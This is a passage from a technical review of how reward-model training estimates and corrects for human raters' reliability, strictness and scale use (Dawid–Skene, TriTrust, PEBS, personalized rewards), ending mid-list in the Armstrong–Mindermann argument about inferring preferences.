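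The example also shows that EM can be overconfident. After one round, it estimates that Ana never accepts an unacceptable answer, based on only four such answers. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, attribute this overconfidence to the method often producing probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. They prefer a Bayesian version that starts with a weak assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time. When they applied it to the anaesthetists' data, the most common mistakes were one grade off, and only five of the 45 patients' grades remained noticeably uncertain.

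### Later models

*Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009) makes the chance of a correct label depend on the item's difficulty as well as the rater's skill. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) gives each item a difficulty, a chance of being guessed correctly, and a discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply the item separates good raters from poor ones. MACE assumes that a rater either reports the true category or spams, drawing a label from a personal distribution that doesn't depend on the item. Hierarchical models treat raters as members of a population and use partial pooling, which pulls each rater's estimated matrix toward the population average, more strongly where there are few labels.

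*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun et al., 2018) tested six models on four language datasets. On two small datasets, the models were about as accurate as a majority vote. On a third, in which people judged whether one sentence implies another, the hierarchical Dawid–Skene model and MACE got 93% of labels right, compared with 90% for majority vote. On the fourth, from an online game with many unskilled players, the ordinary Dawid–Skene model got 94% right, the hierarchical version 89% and majority vote 88%. Paun and colleagues suggest that the hierarchical version did poorly because the players formed two groups, a few good ones and many poor ones, and a single population average described neither. Hierarchical models were generally better at predicting held-out labels, because fitting each rater's matrix separately can overfit.

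The game also showed that a rater's accuracy can be misleading. The seven players who admitted to spamming still had a median accuracy of 55%, because some of them nearly always chose the most common category. One such player's confusion matrix had almost identical rows. Each label from this player was about equally likely whatever the true category, so it cancels out when the model calculates γ.

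### Rationality and flipping

When raters compare two responses, the difference in quality Δu is a natural measure of how easy the item is. The rationality model uses it directly:

P(rater j chooses the better response) = σ(β_j·Δu)

A simpler alternative assumes that every pair has a right answer, which rater j reverses with a fixed probability r_j. Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, fit this flip model with EM. They predict the right answer from features of the two items, update that prediction using the raters' choices, and then re-estimate the predictor and each rater's r_j. In a third model, Crowd-BT, the rater first chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model and then reports the opposite with a fixed probability.

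The table compares the three models using a β_j of 2.2 and a flip probability of 10%. For Crowd-BT, the first choice uses the same β_j.

| Difference in quality | Rationality model | Flip model | Crowd-BT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (hard pair) | 55.5% | 90% | 54.4% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 90% | 82.0% |
| 3 (easy pair) | 99.9% | 90% | 89.9% |

The rationality model and the flip model agree only when the reward difference is 1. The flip model treats the rater's choice on a hard pair as far more reliable than the rationality model does. On an easy pair, the rationality model gives a careless click almost no probability, so one wrong choice adds 6.6 to its loss, against 2.3 for the flip model. A few slips can therefore noticeably distort the fitted reward.

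The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provide some evidence about which model is more realistic. Raters repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones, whereas the two rates should be equal under the flip model. They also reversed about a quarter of their strong preferences, which suggests that some errors have little to do with difficulty. A combined model like Crowd-BT may therefore be closer to the truth.

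Estimating β_j also differs from giving unreliable raters less weight. Take the two raters from the discussion of pooling, with slopes of 3 and 0.5. If a developer gives the first 90% of the weight and the second 10%, a quality difference of 1 produces a fitted gap of 2.44, and a difference of 3 produces a gap of 3.98. The second gap should be three times the first but is only 1.6 times as large, slightly worse than with equal weights. A model with the correct β_j for each rater recovers the right proportions because it accounts for the second rater's less consistent choices.

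### When a less rational rater is more informative

A reward model can sometimes learn more from a rater who makes more mistakes. Suppose a developer already knows that response A is better than B but not whether the difference is 0.5 or 2. A rater with a β of 10 chooses A at least 99% of the time in either case, so their choices are almost no help in estimating the difference. A rater with a β of 1 chooses A 62% of the time if the difference is 0.5 and 88% if it is 2, so a few dozen of their choices would usually be enough to distinguish the two.

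Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) built a method on this idea in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*. Before each comparison, the method calculates which rater's answer should most reduce the expected error in the learned reward, and asks that rater. They tested it on simulated restaurant recommendations, with 21 raters whose β ranged from 0 to 4. The true reward depended on three restaurant features, such as cleanliness. Over 100 questions, choosing raters this way produced more accurate rewards than always asking the most rational rater, choosing at random, or always asking a rater with a β of 1. The method tended to choose highly rational raters at first, while it was learning which restaurants were better, and less rational ones later, to learn how much better they were.

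The advantage comes from learning how much better one response is than another, which matters when a reward model steers further training. A developer who only wants to know which of two responses is better should still ask the most rational rater. Barnett and colleagues also assume that each rater's β is known and that raters have no systematic biases. Mistakes that came from a feedback strategy would not reveal the size of the difference in this way. Ben, for example, may choose the worse response every time because it has fewer errors, however large the difference in quality. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) extends the problem to raters who also differ in expertise and cost, and lets the learner decide when to ask as well as whom.

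### Reliability-aware training of language models

Huang and colleagues apply the Dawid–Skene model to preference data. Their confusion matrix has three categories, one for each response being better and one for a tie. EM infers the most probable category for each pair, and they discard the pairs it classifies as ties. They then average the diagonal of each rater's matrix to get one reliability score, q_j, and use it to measure agreement on each pair:

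s_i = 1 − H_i

H_i is the entropy of the raters' votes, with votes weighted by q_j and ties excluded. It is 0 if all votes go to one response and 1 if the weighted votes split evenly. The method multiplies the pair's loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) by (tanh(s_i/λ) + 1)/2. With λ = 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair 0.5, so the split pair still counts more than half as much as the unanimous one.

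They tested the method on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, where they used list positions in place of raters. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO on MultiPref. Both benchmarks measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, and the AlpacaEval figure is corrected for answer length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
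| DPO on combined labels | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| With inferred labels and agreement weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| With inferred labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| With agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |

Inferring the labels accounts for most of the gain. This step also raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so the method trained on fewer disputed pairs. Removing the pairs annotators were least confident about gave 36.1% and 45.2%, so filtering alone may explain part of the improvement. A more direct test would remove the same number of pairs based on disagreement, without estimating anyone's reliability. The benefit also varied between models and training methods. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the Arena-Hard result fell from 78.2% to 77.1% under DPO but rose from 82.8% to 85.2% under SimPO, another training method.

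The reliability scores should be treated with caution. They averaged 0.646 in MultiPref, but Huang and colleagues found that most scores below 0.4 belonged to annotators who had labelled very few pairs. A hierarchical model would have pulled those scores toward the average.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* instead predicts a rater's β from information about the person, such as age or education. The predicted β is a fixed baseline plus a weighted sum of these characteristics. The baseline has to be fixed because otherwise one could double every β and halve every reward without changing the predicted choices. The loss is easy to minimize over either the rewards or the weights when the other is held fixed, so the algorithm alternates between small steps on each. The paper proves that the algorithm converges if it starts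 close enough to the true values.

The method also produces a confidence interval for each reward. A developer who generates several answers can choose the one whose interval has the highest lower end, instead of the one with the highest estimated reward. This avoids answers that look good only because the estimate is uncertain, and the paper reports that it can improve the selected answers. Sharing information between similar people also helps when each rater supplies few judgments. But the method can misclassify a group's shared feedback strategy as low rationality. If former copy editors mostly mark errors, for example, it could rate them all as unreliable.

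### Signed trust

The method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, called TriTrust, gives each rater a trust parameter α_j that can be negative:

P(rater j chooses response 1) = σ(α_j·(r_1 − r_2))

A positive trust parameter α_j means that rater j's choices tend to agree with the learned reward, and a value near zero means that they are unrelated to it. If α_j is negative, the method learns from the opposite of each choice. Training adjusts the reward and all the trust parameters together, and different raters can judge entirely different pairs.

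Reversing the sign of every reward and every α_j would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the method relies on most of the informative raters being right. It starts with the same positive α_j for every rater and all rewards at zero, so its first step is an ordinary pooled fit dominated by the majority. In simulations with three reliable raters and one who reversed the usual preferences, the method learned the right direction in all 200 runs, but in only 36% when training began from large random rewards. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, it always learned the wrong direction.

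The method also helped train simulated robots. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, with one of four raters reversed, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time. RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons, reached about half that rate, and a standard method that pools all feedback stayed near zero. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, the score was 533 with two reliable raters, two random ones and one reversed one. It fell to 263 when a third random rater replaced the reversed one, because a consistently wrong rater is informative, unlike a random one.

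TriTrust also scored about 950 on the walking task, compared with about 850 for a Crowd-BT-style learner. Either model could represent the reliable, random and reversed raters in the simulation, so the difference probably comes from how training adjusted the parameters and isn't evidence that TriTrust models raters more accurately. Human raters are unlikely to fit these three types neatly. When a simulated rater reversed only some choices, TriTrust's estimated trust was near zero or slightly positive, so it gave that rater little weight.

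### When a strategy looks like noise

The main objection to reliability scores is that they can treat a consistent strategy as random error. Suppose two raters compare responses and may call a tie. The first is cautious. When one response is better, she chooses it half the time and calls a tie otherwise, and she always recognizes a true tie. The second is careless and, in every case, gives the right verdict two thirds of the time and each wrong verdict one sixth of the time. If the score is the average of the confusion matrix's diagonal, the cautious rater gets (0.5 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67, the same as the careless one, even though she is always right when she names a winner.

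In Huang and colleagues' scheme, EM uses the full matrices to infer the labels, so it treats these raters differently. The agreement weights use only q_j, so they count the two raters' votes for a winner equally. Filtering out raters with low scores would also discard the cautious rater's reliable verdicts.

A full confusion matrix largely solves this problem for strict raters. Suppose a strict rater accepts 60% of acceptable answers and 5% of unacceptable ones. Her average accuracy across the two kinds is 77.5%, the same as that of a rater who is right 77.5% of the time on each, but a confusion matrix distinguishes the two raters because it records accuracy on each kind separately.

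| | Odds that the answer is acceptable, after the rater accepts it | After the rater rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | Multiplied by 12 | Multiplied by 0.42 |
| Rater with equal error rates | Multiplied by 3.4 | Multiplied by 0.29 |

The strict rater's acceptance is much stronger evidence than the other's, and her rejection is somewhat weaker evidence. A model with only one reliability number per rater would treat the two alike. In a real example from Pullin and colleagues, five dentists looked for tooth decay in X-rays. Four were better at recognizing healthy teeth than decayed ones, and the fifth was better at recognizing decayed ones. A model with more than one reliability number per rater can use both kinds of dentist without rating either as worse overall.

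This reply is less useful for comparisons, because neither "the first response is better" nor "the second response is better" is a higher category than the other, so being strict does not favour either one. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter recommend using the same error rate for both categories in such cases, which leaves one reliability number per rater. A larger matrix can still represent a rater who calls many ties or favours the second response on the screen, but it cannot represent a strategy that depends on the responses' content.

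Ben, who marks only errors, has such a strategy. Suppose the better response has fewer errors in 70% of pairs and more errors in the other 30%. Ben is always right on the first kind of pair and always wrong on the second, so a model fitted to the true labels would estimate that he flips 30% of his choices at random. It would then treat each choice as 7 to 3 evidence for the response he picked. That gives his choices too little weight in the pairs where he is always right, and it still counts them as evidence for the worse response in the pairs where he is always wrong. Dev's scores depend on the answer he read before, and a matrix based only on the true category would also treat that dependence as noise.

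Shared strategies also violate the assumption that raters err independently. If three equally strict raters reject an answer, the Dawid–Skene model multiplies the odds by 0.42 three times, which turns even odds into about 13 to 1 against the answer. But if all three have the same opinion and apply the same standard, the second and third rejections add no information, and the odds should be only about 2.4 to 1 against.

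If most raters share a strategy, the model can treat that strategy as the correct standard. With three raters like Ben and two like Eva, who counts only strengths, it would infer that the response with fewer errors is better and that the two like Eva are unreliable. TriTrust could even reverse those two raters' choices if they disagreed with the majority often enough. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* warns that inverting a dissenting source could override legitimate minority views.

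Gupta and Narayanan offer a partial solution in a second version of their model, where a rater's chance of flipping depends on the pair. This version could learn that Ben is reliable except when the better response has more errors. It needs enough of his judgments on both kinds of pair to do this. It also needs some other evidence of which response is better, because it will not correct his judgments if most of the panel judges as he does.

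## Estimating each rater's scale and correcting for it

A developer can use a reliability score to decide how far to trust a rater, but a strict rater may deserve full trust once the developer converts her scores to a common scale. The conversion requires estimating each rater's offset and slope, and most raters give too few scores to estimate these well.

### Standardizing the scores

The simplest correction subtracts a rater's average from each of that rater's scores and divides by their standard deviation:

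z_ij = (s_ij − mean_j)/sd_j

Ana, who is strict, gave answers A, B and C scores of 7, 5 and 1. Chloe, who avoids the ends of the scale, gave them 7, 6 and 4. After standardizing, both raters' scores are 0.87, 0.22 and −1.09. The formula removes differences in severity and scale use in one step, and it doesn't require knowing the true quality of the answers.

This works because Ana and Chloe scored the same answers. Suppose instead that two perfectly accurate raters score different answers. The first scores answers worth 9, 8 and 7, and the second scores answers worth 5, 4 and 3. The formula converts both sets of scores to 1, 0 and −1, so the answer worth 7 ends up well below the answer worth 5, because the formula removes the difference in answer quality as if it were a difference in leniency.

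In *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, Knowles (2021) describes the same problem at the main annual machine translation competition, which ranked systems by standardized scores. A raw score of 50 becomes 0 if the rater's other scores are 25, 50 and 75. It becomes 0.39 if they are 0, 25 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 75 and 100. A system therefore gains from sharing a rater with a very bad system. The risk grew in 2019, when raters began to score whole documents in order and a batch no longer had to include every system. In simulations with the competition's data, Knowles found that one unusually good or bad system could change the ranking of the others.

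One remedy is to have all raters score a shared calibration set and to compute each rater's mean and standard deviation from that set alone. In *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, Knowles and Lo (2024) examined such sets from the 2022 competition and found that raters used the 0–100 scale very differently even for identical translations.

Another remedy is to have one rater score all the systems' outputs for the same text, so that the rater's severity affects every system equally. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated many small studies by sampling from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators, and checked how often a repeated study confirmed all the clear differences found in the original. They strongly recommend assigning all of a text's outputs to one rater. Their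 recommendation to standardize ratings is weaker, because standardizing helped most in studies that did not follow their other advice.

Another weakness of standardizing is that a rater's standard deviation includes random error, so random scores end up with the same spread as careful ones. The mean and standard deviation are also unreliable when estimated from only a few scores.

### Partial pooling

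Partial pooling addresses the shortage of data by combining a rater's own estimate with the average for all raters:

pooled estimate = ω × (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (average rater)

ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

For offsets, τ² is the variance of the true offsets across raters, and V is the variance of the random error in this rater's estimate. The weight ω minimizes the expected squared error, ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ². The first term comes from noise in the rater's scores, and the second from the rater's real difference from the average.

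Raj estimated these quantities on PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100. The variance of the offsets was 115.7, so a typical rater was about 10.8 points above or below the average. Individual scores varied around the predicted scores with a standard deviation of 23.5, so V is 23.5²/n for a rater with n ratings. The table applies these figures to two raters who both appear to be 20 points stricter than average.

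| | Rater with 5 ratings | Rater with 50 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| V | 110.5 | 11.0 |
| ω | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Offset after pooling | −10.2 | −18.3 |
| Typical error if one assumes an average rater | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Typical error of the rater's own estimate | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| Typical error after pooling | 7.5 | 3.2 |

After five ratings, estimating a rater's scale from those ratings alone is hardly better than assuming an average rater, but combining the two is clearly better than either. After 50 ratings, combining them makes almost no difference.

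### How PEBS works

Raj applies partial pooling to reward models in a method called PEBS, for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It has four steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's comparisons. For PRISM, Raj fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which then predicted 64% of choices by raters it had not been trained on.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line, s_ij = a_j·r_i + b_j + error, where r_i is the reward model's number for response i.
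3. Estimate how much the true slopes vary. Fitted slopes differ partly by chance, so τ² is their variance minus the average V. If the result is negative, set it to zero, which gives every rater the average slope. Do the same for the offsets.
4. Pull each rater's slope and offset toward the average, using a separate ω for each.

For a slope, V is the error variance divided by the product of the number of ratings and the variance of the rewards among the responses the rater scored. A slope is therefore hard to estimate if those responses were all about equally good. Raj reports a τ² of 26.2 for slopes on PRISM. If the rewards have a variance of 1, ω is only 0.19 after five ratings and 0.70 after 50.

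PEBS does not retrain the reward model. It changes only how the model's output becomes a prediction of a particular rater's score.

Unlike standardizing, fitting a line can in principle allow for the quality of the responses a rater saw, but it does so poorly on PRISM. Raj's implementation subtracts each rater's average reward before fitting the line, so b_j is that rater's average score, and a rater who saw better responses will look lenient. Skipping the subtraction would not help much, because PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, and a reward model trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt learns little about whether one prompt got better answers than another. b_j is still suitable for predicting the same rater's other scores, but it does not measure severity alone.

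### How well PEBS predicts scores

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters, fitting the lines to four fifths of each rater's scores and predicting the rest.

| How rewards become scores | Root-mean-square error | Compared with one global line |
|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 27.13 | 6.3% higher |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | – |
| A line for each rater, without pooling | 23.73 | 7.02% lower |
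| PEBS | 23.33 | 8.58% lower |

The improvement is statistically clear, with a confidence interval from 7.59% to 9.42%, but small in absolute terms, lowering an error of about 25 points by two.

Nearly all of PEBS's improvement on PRISM comes from correcting the offsets. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses, so most of PEBS's improvement comes from knowing each rater's average score.

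The gain fell to 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations, perhaps because a rater's scores within one conversation resemble each other. P-GenRM, a method that sorts raters into learned prototypes, achieved 8.13% on the same test, though it needs extra computation for every prediction.

A fixed line would also fail if a rater's severity changed with fatigue or mood, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests it might. On PRISM, predicting later scores from earlier ones still gave a gain of 7.55%, so any such drift was probably modest.

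On PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%. This is better evidence of differences between raters, because all 100 of them rated the same 150 prompts, so none could seem lenient just because of which prompts they were given. However, correcting only the offsets made predictions worse, and so did correcting only the slopes. If b_j is a rater's average score, using it should help by itself, and the paper does not explain why it did not.

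### Where PEBS fails

Even with partial pooling, PEBS was worse than the global line when it had only around three ratings from a rater. It beat the global line once it had five, while lines fitted without pooling needed 20 to break even. With the correct τ² and V, partial pooling cannot do worse than the global line on average at any number of ratings, so the estimates of these variances must have been wrong. Raj advises using the global line until a rater has supplied five ratings.

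PEBS also made predictions worse for 392 of the 1,394 PRISM raters (28.1%), partly by chance and partly because of how the method works. If a rater is truly 30 points stricter than average but has given only five ratings, PEBS will on average treat them as only about 15 points stricter. If people from under-represented groups tend to supply fewer ratings, PEBS pulls their estimates toward the majority more strongly than it pulls other raters' estimates. Raj recommends a separate check on such raters where unusual views matter.

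The results on other base models are mixed. Three reward models showed gains on both PRISM and PluriHarms. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so in a further test Raj treated its five quality scores as five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence scores, PEBS reduced the error in those scores by 42% for Phi-3-medium-14B but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small-22B was inconclusive.

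The Llama and Yi reward models gave nearly the same number to every response. Fitting a line to such outputs means matching large differences in score to tiny differences in reward, which could make the fit unstable, though Raj does not claim to have established the cause. The "raters" in this test were criteria, so the result is better evidence about when line-fitting fails than about human raters.

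PEBS also failed on MultiPref, where raters say on a five-point scale how strongly they prefer one response to the other. Raj derived a formula that forecasts the gain from the variances and the number of ratings per rater. It was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets of numerical ratings, but for MultiPref it forecast a gain of 17.96% when the actual gain was 0.47%. The method assumes that offsets, slopes and errors follow normal distributions, which does not fit ratings limited to a few ordered categories.

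### Why the ranking stays the same

If a rater's slope is positive, a_j·r_1 + b_j is greater than a_j·r_2 + b_j exactly when r_1 is greater than r_2. The corrected model therefore ranks any pair of responses for that rater in the same order as the uncorrected one. On PRISM, both models predicted 68.34% of choices correctly. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope after pooling, but this did not change the accuracy.

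The correction can still change the model's confidence. The Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, mostly because of a minority of raters. The improvement must come from the slopes, although Raj attributes it to raters with unusual offsets, because an offset cancels when one person judges both responses.

Confidence matters when training a language model on the reward. In a reinforcement learning test by Raj, training on the uncorrected reward collapsed once the model had moved some distance from its starting point, but training on the corrected reward did not. Part of this difference could arise because multiplying a reward by a number below 1 has the same effect as strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

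Raj also used the corrected reward to relabel PRISM's preference pairs and trained new models on the new labels with direct preference optimization. Accuracy on pairs from raters left out of training rose by 8.81 percentage points for Llama-3-8B in a single run, and by 12.90 points for Mistral-7B averaged over seven runs. The correction probably didn't cause these gains. If each pair is relabelled with a single rater's line, and that line has a positive slope, the new label is the same one the uncorrected reward model would have given. The gains could then come from replacing noisy human choices with a reward model's more consistent ones. Training a model on labels from the uncorrected reward would show whether the correction contributed.

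### Does a slope measure scale use or values?

PEBS interprets a_j as the number of points a rater gives per unit of reward. But the line relates the rater's scores to rewards from the shared model, which may not reflect what the rater wants.

Suppose a rater uses the full scale but cares about different things from most people, so her opinions have a correlation of 0.5 with the shared reward. If her opinions and the shared reward have the same spread, her fitted slope is 0.5. Chloe, who agrees with everyone but halves every difference, also has a slope of 0.5. PEBS would treat both raters as compressing the scale.

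Raj concedes that differences in values dominate the variation in slopes on PRISM. The evidence is that slopes vary between raters about 16 times as much as rating noise would explain. This rules out noise as the main cause, but a stable habit of avoiding the ends of the scale would produce the same ratio, so the cause could be either values or strategy.

The answer affects how a developer should use the slopes, because dividing scores by 0.5 restores Chloe's opinions but exaggerates the other rater's disagreement with everyone else.

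### Reward models for individual raters

Personalized reward models go further and let the reward itself vary between people. Their designs differ mainly in how much the raters share.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each rater a set of weights on features that all raters share:

r_j(x, y) = w_j1·φ_1(x, y) + w_j2·φ_2(x, y) + …

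The developer fits the features φ and the weights w_j together, using comparisons labelled with rater identifiers. To add a new person, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights, which takes few comparisons. Other methods compress a person's earlier choices into a rater embedding, a list of numbers that the reward model takes as an extra input. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes methods that instead put earlier choices, or a written summary of them, into the reward model's prompt.

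Clustering allows less variety. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) train several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. At the other extreme, a developer could train a separate network for every rater, which could learn any scoring rule but only from that rater's data. Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too many features can end up as a collection of such separate networks. Park and colleagues describe a trade-off between a pooled model, which is biased because raters differ, and individual models, which are noisy because each has less data.

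In these models, a rater's offset cancels when the data are comparisons, and a rater's slope multiplies all of that rater's weights by the same number. A model with a single feature and positive weights is therefore the same as the rationality model, with w_j in place of β_j. If the features are strengths and errors, Ben's weights are 0 and −3 and Eva's are 2 and 0, and the model treats this difference in feedback strategy as a difference in what Ben and Eva want.

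Clustering can also separate raters who agree. Suppose two raters share the same opinions, but one has a slope of 3 and the other has a slope of 0.5, so the first chooses more consistently. A reward model with large gaps between the rewards for different responses predicts the first rater best, and one with small gaps predicts the second best. The two raters would end up in different clusters, although both reward models rank every response identically.

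*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by defining a group as people who rank everything in the same order. Strict and lenient raters then belong to the same group, but Ben and Eva still belong to different ones. The method does not need rater identifiers. It goes through the collected preferences in random order, discarding candidate reward functions that fail each one, and repeats this with new orders to build a varied set of reward functions.

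### Do personal rewards predict choices better?

*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) tries clustering on OpenAI's summary comparisons. It learns embeddings for 21 workers, divides the workers into two groups, and trains a reward model for each group. The pooled model predicted 52.1% of choices, and the group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. These gains are too small to mean much without error bars, especially since all three models did barely better than guessing.

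*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) provides a much stronger test. It splits each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, w_j = w̄ + δ_j, and measures what the deviations contribute. On Community Alignment, the shared part predicted held-out choices about 3 percentage points better than an existing reward model, and setting every deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a rater's own weights predicted that rater's choices no better than someone else's weights did. Personal weights did not help even for raters with more than 200 comparisons, and they lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for new raters with only five.

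The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. In synthetic data where raters often wanted opposite things, personal weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared set. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They note that the method could still have missed preferences that were weaker or that their representation of the text does not capture.

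They also found a data-formatting error behind some earlier, more favourable results. The released code for LoRe, a well-known personalization method, stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could tell them apart by punctuation alone. Fixing this lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

Many other tests cannot show how much ordinary raters differ. According to *Using Context Is Not Enough*, three widely used benchmarks construct or simulate users to have different preferences. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses real people, but only those whose data suit personalization, which leaves 723 of PRISM's 1,500 participants and 131 of Chatbot Arena's 13,383 users.

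On PRISM, personal corrections improve predictions of raters' scores, as PEBS shows, but personal rewards do not improve predictions of their choices. One would expect this pattern if raters differed more in how they use the scale than in which response they prefer. It is harder to reconcile with Raj's view that the slopes mostly reflect values, because raters with clearly different values should also make predictably different choices. Still, most PRISM participants provided little data, so the failure to find personal preferences there is weaker evidence than the same failure on Community Alignment.

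### Personalization when raters share values

The usual argument for personalization assumes that people want different things. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. In that example, a pooled reward values both answers equally and satisfies neither person. Barreto and colleagues imagine a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, so any single answer disappoints about half of them.

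That reasoning fails if the 49% chose differently only because of how they rate answers. Ben scores the short answer about tomatoes above the long one, although the long one is better by his own standard. A chatbot personalized for Ben would give him the short one, because the model has learned his rating habit as a preference. Predicting his ratings more accurately would therefore make the chatbot less useful to him.

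Written profiles of raters can also mix up a rater's scale with their values. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), a language model summarizes each annotator's labels in a "value profile", which has headings for score bias and judging criteria, among others, and includes comments on how strict the annotator is. A system that relied on such a profile would treat strictness as one of the annotator's values.

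Personal terms may still be worth fitting when raters share the same values, if the developer uses them only while training the reward model. Feature weights can describe the difference between Ben and Eva, which a single line per rater cannot. The developer could fit personal weights so that each rater's habits distort the shared part less, then discard the deviations and train the chatbot on w̄ alone. The split that Eldagla and colleagues use makes this easy. Fitting personal weights could also prevent some of the reversals that arise when consistent and inconsistent raters judge different pairs.

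But the shared part is still an average of the raters' habits. If half the raters judge like Ben and half like Eva, the average weights are 1 point per strength and −1.5 per error. The long answer's three extra strengths and two extra errors cancel under these weights, so it ties with the short one, even though it is 2.5 points better by the standard that Ben and Eva share. Personal terms can show that raters judge differently, but finding the right weights requires information from outside the ratings.

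### Rescaling scores from written explanations

A rater's own explanation of a score is one source of such information. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023), eight crowdworkers judged whether language models' answers to questions about news articles were complete. Five of them rated each answer "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" or "missing all", and explained why. In one case, workers disagreed about whether the missing information was major or minor, even though several of them pointed to the same omission.

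The researchers gave GPT-4 the article, the worker's label and explanation, and a rubric, and asked for a score from 0 to 100. The rubric deducts 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for a missing major one. Judgments from a strict worker and a lenient one should then receive similar scores if both describe the same omission. Unlike PEBS, this method can score a judgment without the rater's other scores. The researchers can also write or change the rubric after collecting the judgments.

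As a test, three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the workers' judgments. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' mean score by an average of 8.1 points. The difference was 12.9 points without the rubric and 10.1 with a fixed score for each label (100, 70, 30 or 0).

Most of that improvement did not depend on reading individual explanations. When Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each GPT-4 score with the average for its label, the difference was 8.4 points, almost as small as before. For answers labelled "missing major", the fixed score of 30 was closer to the experts' scores than GPT-4's scores were. The experts disagreed with each other by 13 to 22 points on these answers, so there was no precise target to match. Explanations were more useful for "missing minor", where GPT-4 reproduced part of the experts' ranking of answers with that label.

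Rescaling barely changed agreement between workers, with an average rank correlation of 0.33 before and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues regard this as a success because they wanted to preserve real differences of opinion. But rank correlation is a weak test of whether rescaling removed differences in strictness, since a consistently strict worker can still rank answers much as others do.

The rubric also replaces each rater's weights with those of the person who wrote it, which is hard to defend when raters are supposed to represent the public. And the method can use only what raters write down. Ben would explain his scores for a bare answer and a well-explained one with "no errors" both times, and no rubric could recover his preference for the second from those words.

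## What data can separate strategy from values

In the running example, Ben's scores reflect only errors, although he thinks a well-explained answer is better than a bare one. A developer who sees only his scores cannot tell whether he wants a chatbot that explains things well or cares only about errors, and these preferences call for different chatbots.

### The argument that behaviour is not enough

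Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behaviour can settle such a question by itself. Their argument applies to anyone whose goals an AI system tries to infer by watching:

1. What a person does depends on a reward function R, which expresses the person's goals, and on a planner p, which turns goals into actions. The planner contains all the person's habits, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's behaviour, π = p(R).
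2. An observer sees only π. To give the observer every advantage, suppose that π is known perfectly, so that the observer can predict what the person would do in any situation.
3. If nothing restricts the planner, every reward function fits. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway.
4. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

Watching the person in more situations would not help, because in step 2 the observer already has everything that watching could provide. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to argue that the potential harm is large. Whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

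Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, so one might hope to do the same here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits must produce π, so it cannot be much simpler than π itself. But a short program can turn π into any of three absurd pairs, which are therefore about as simple as a pair can be:

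- The person wants nothing and does π regardless.
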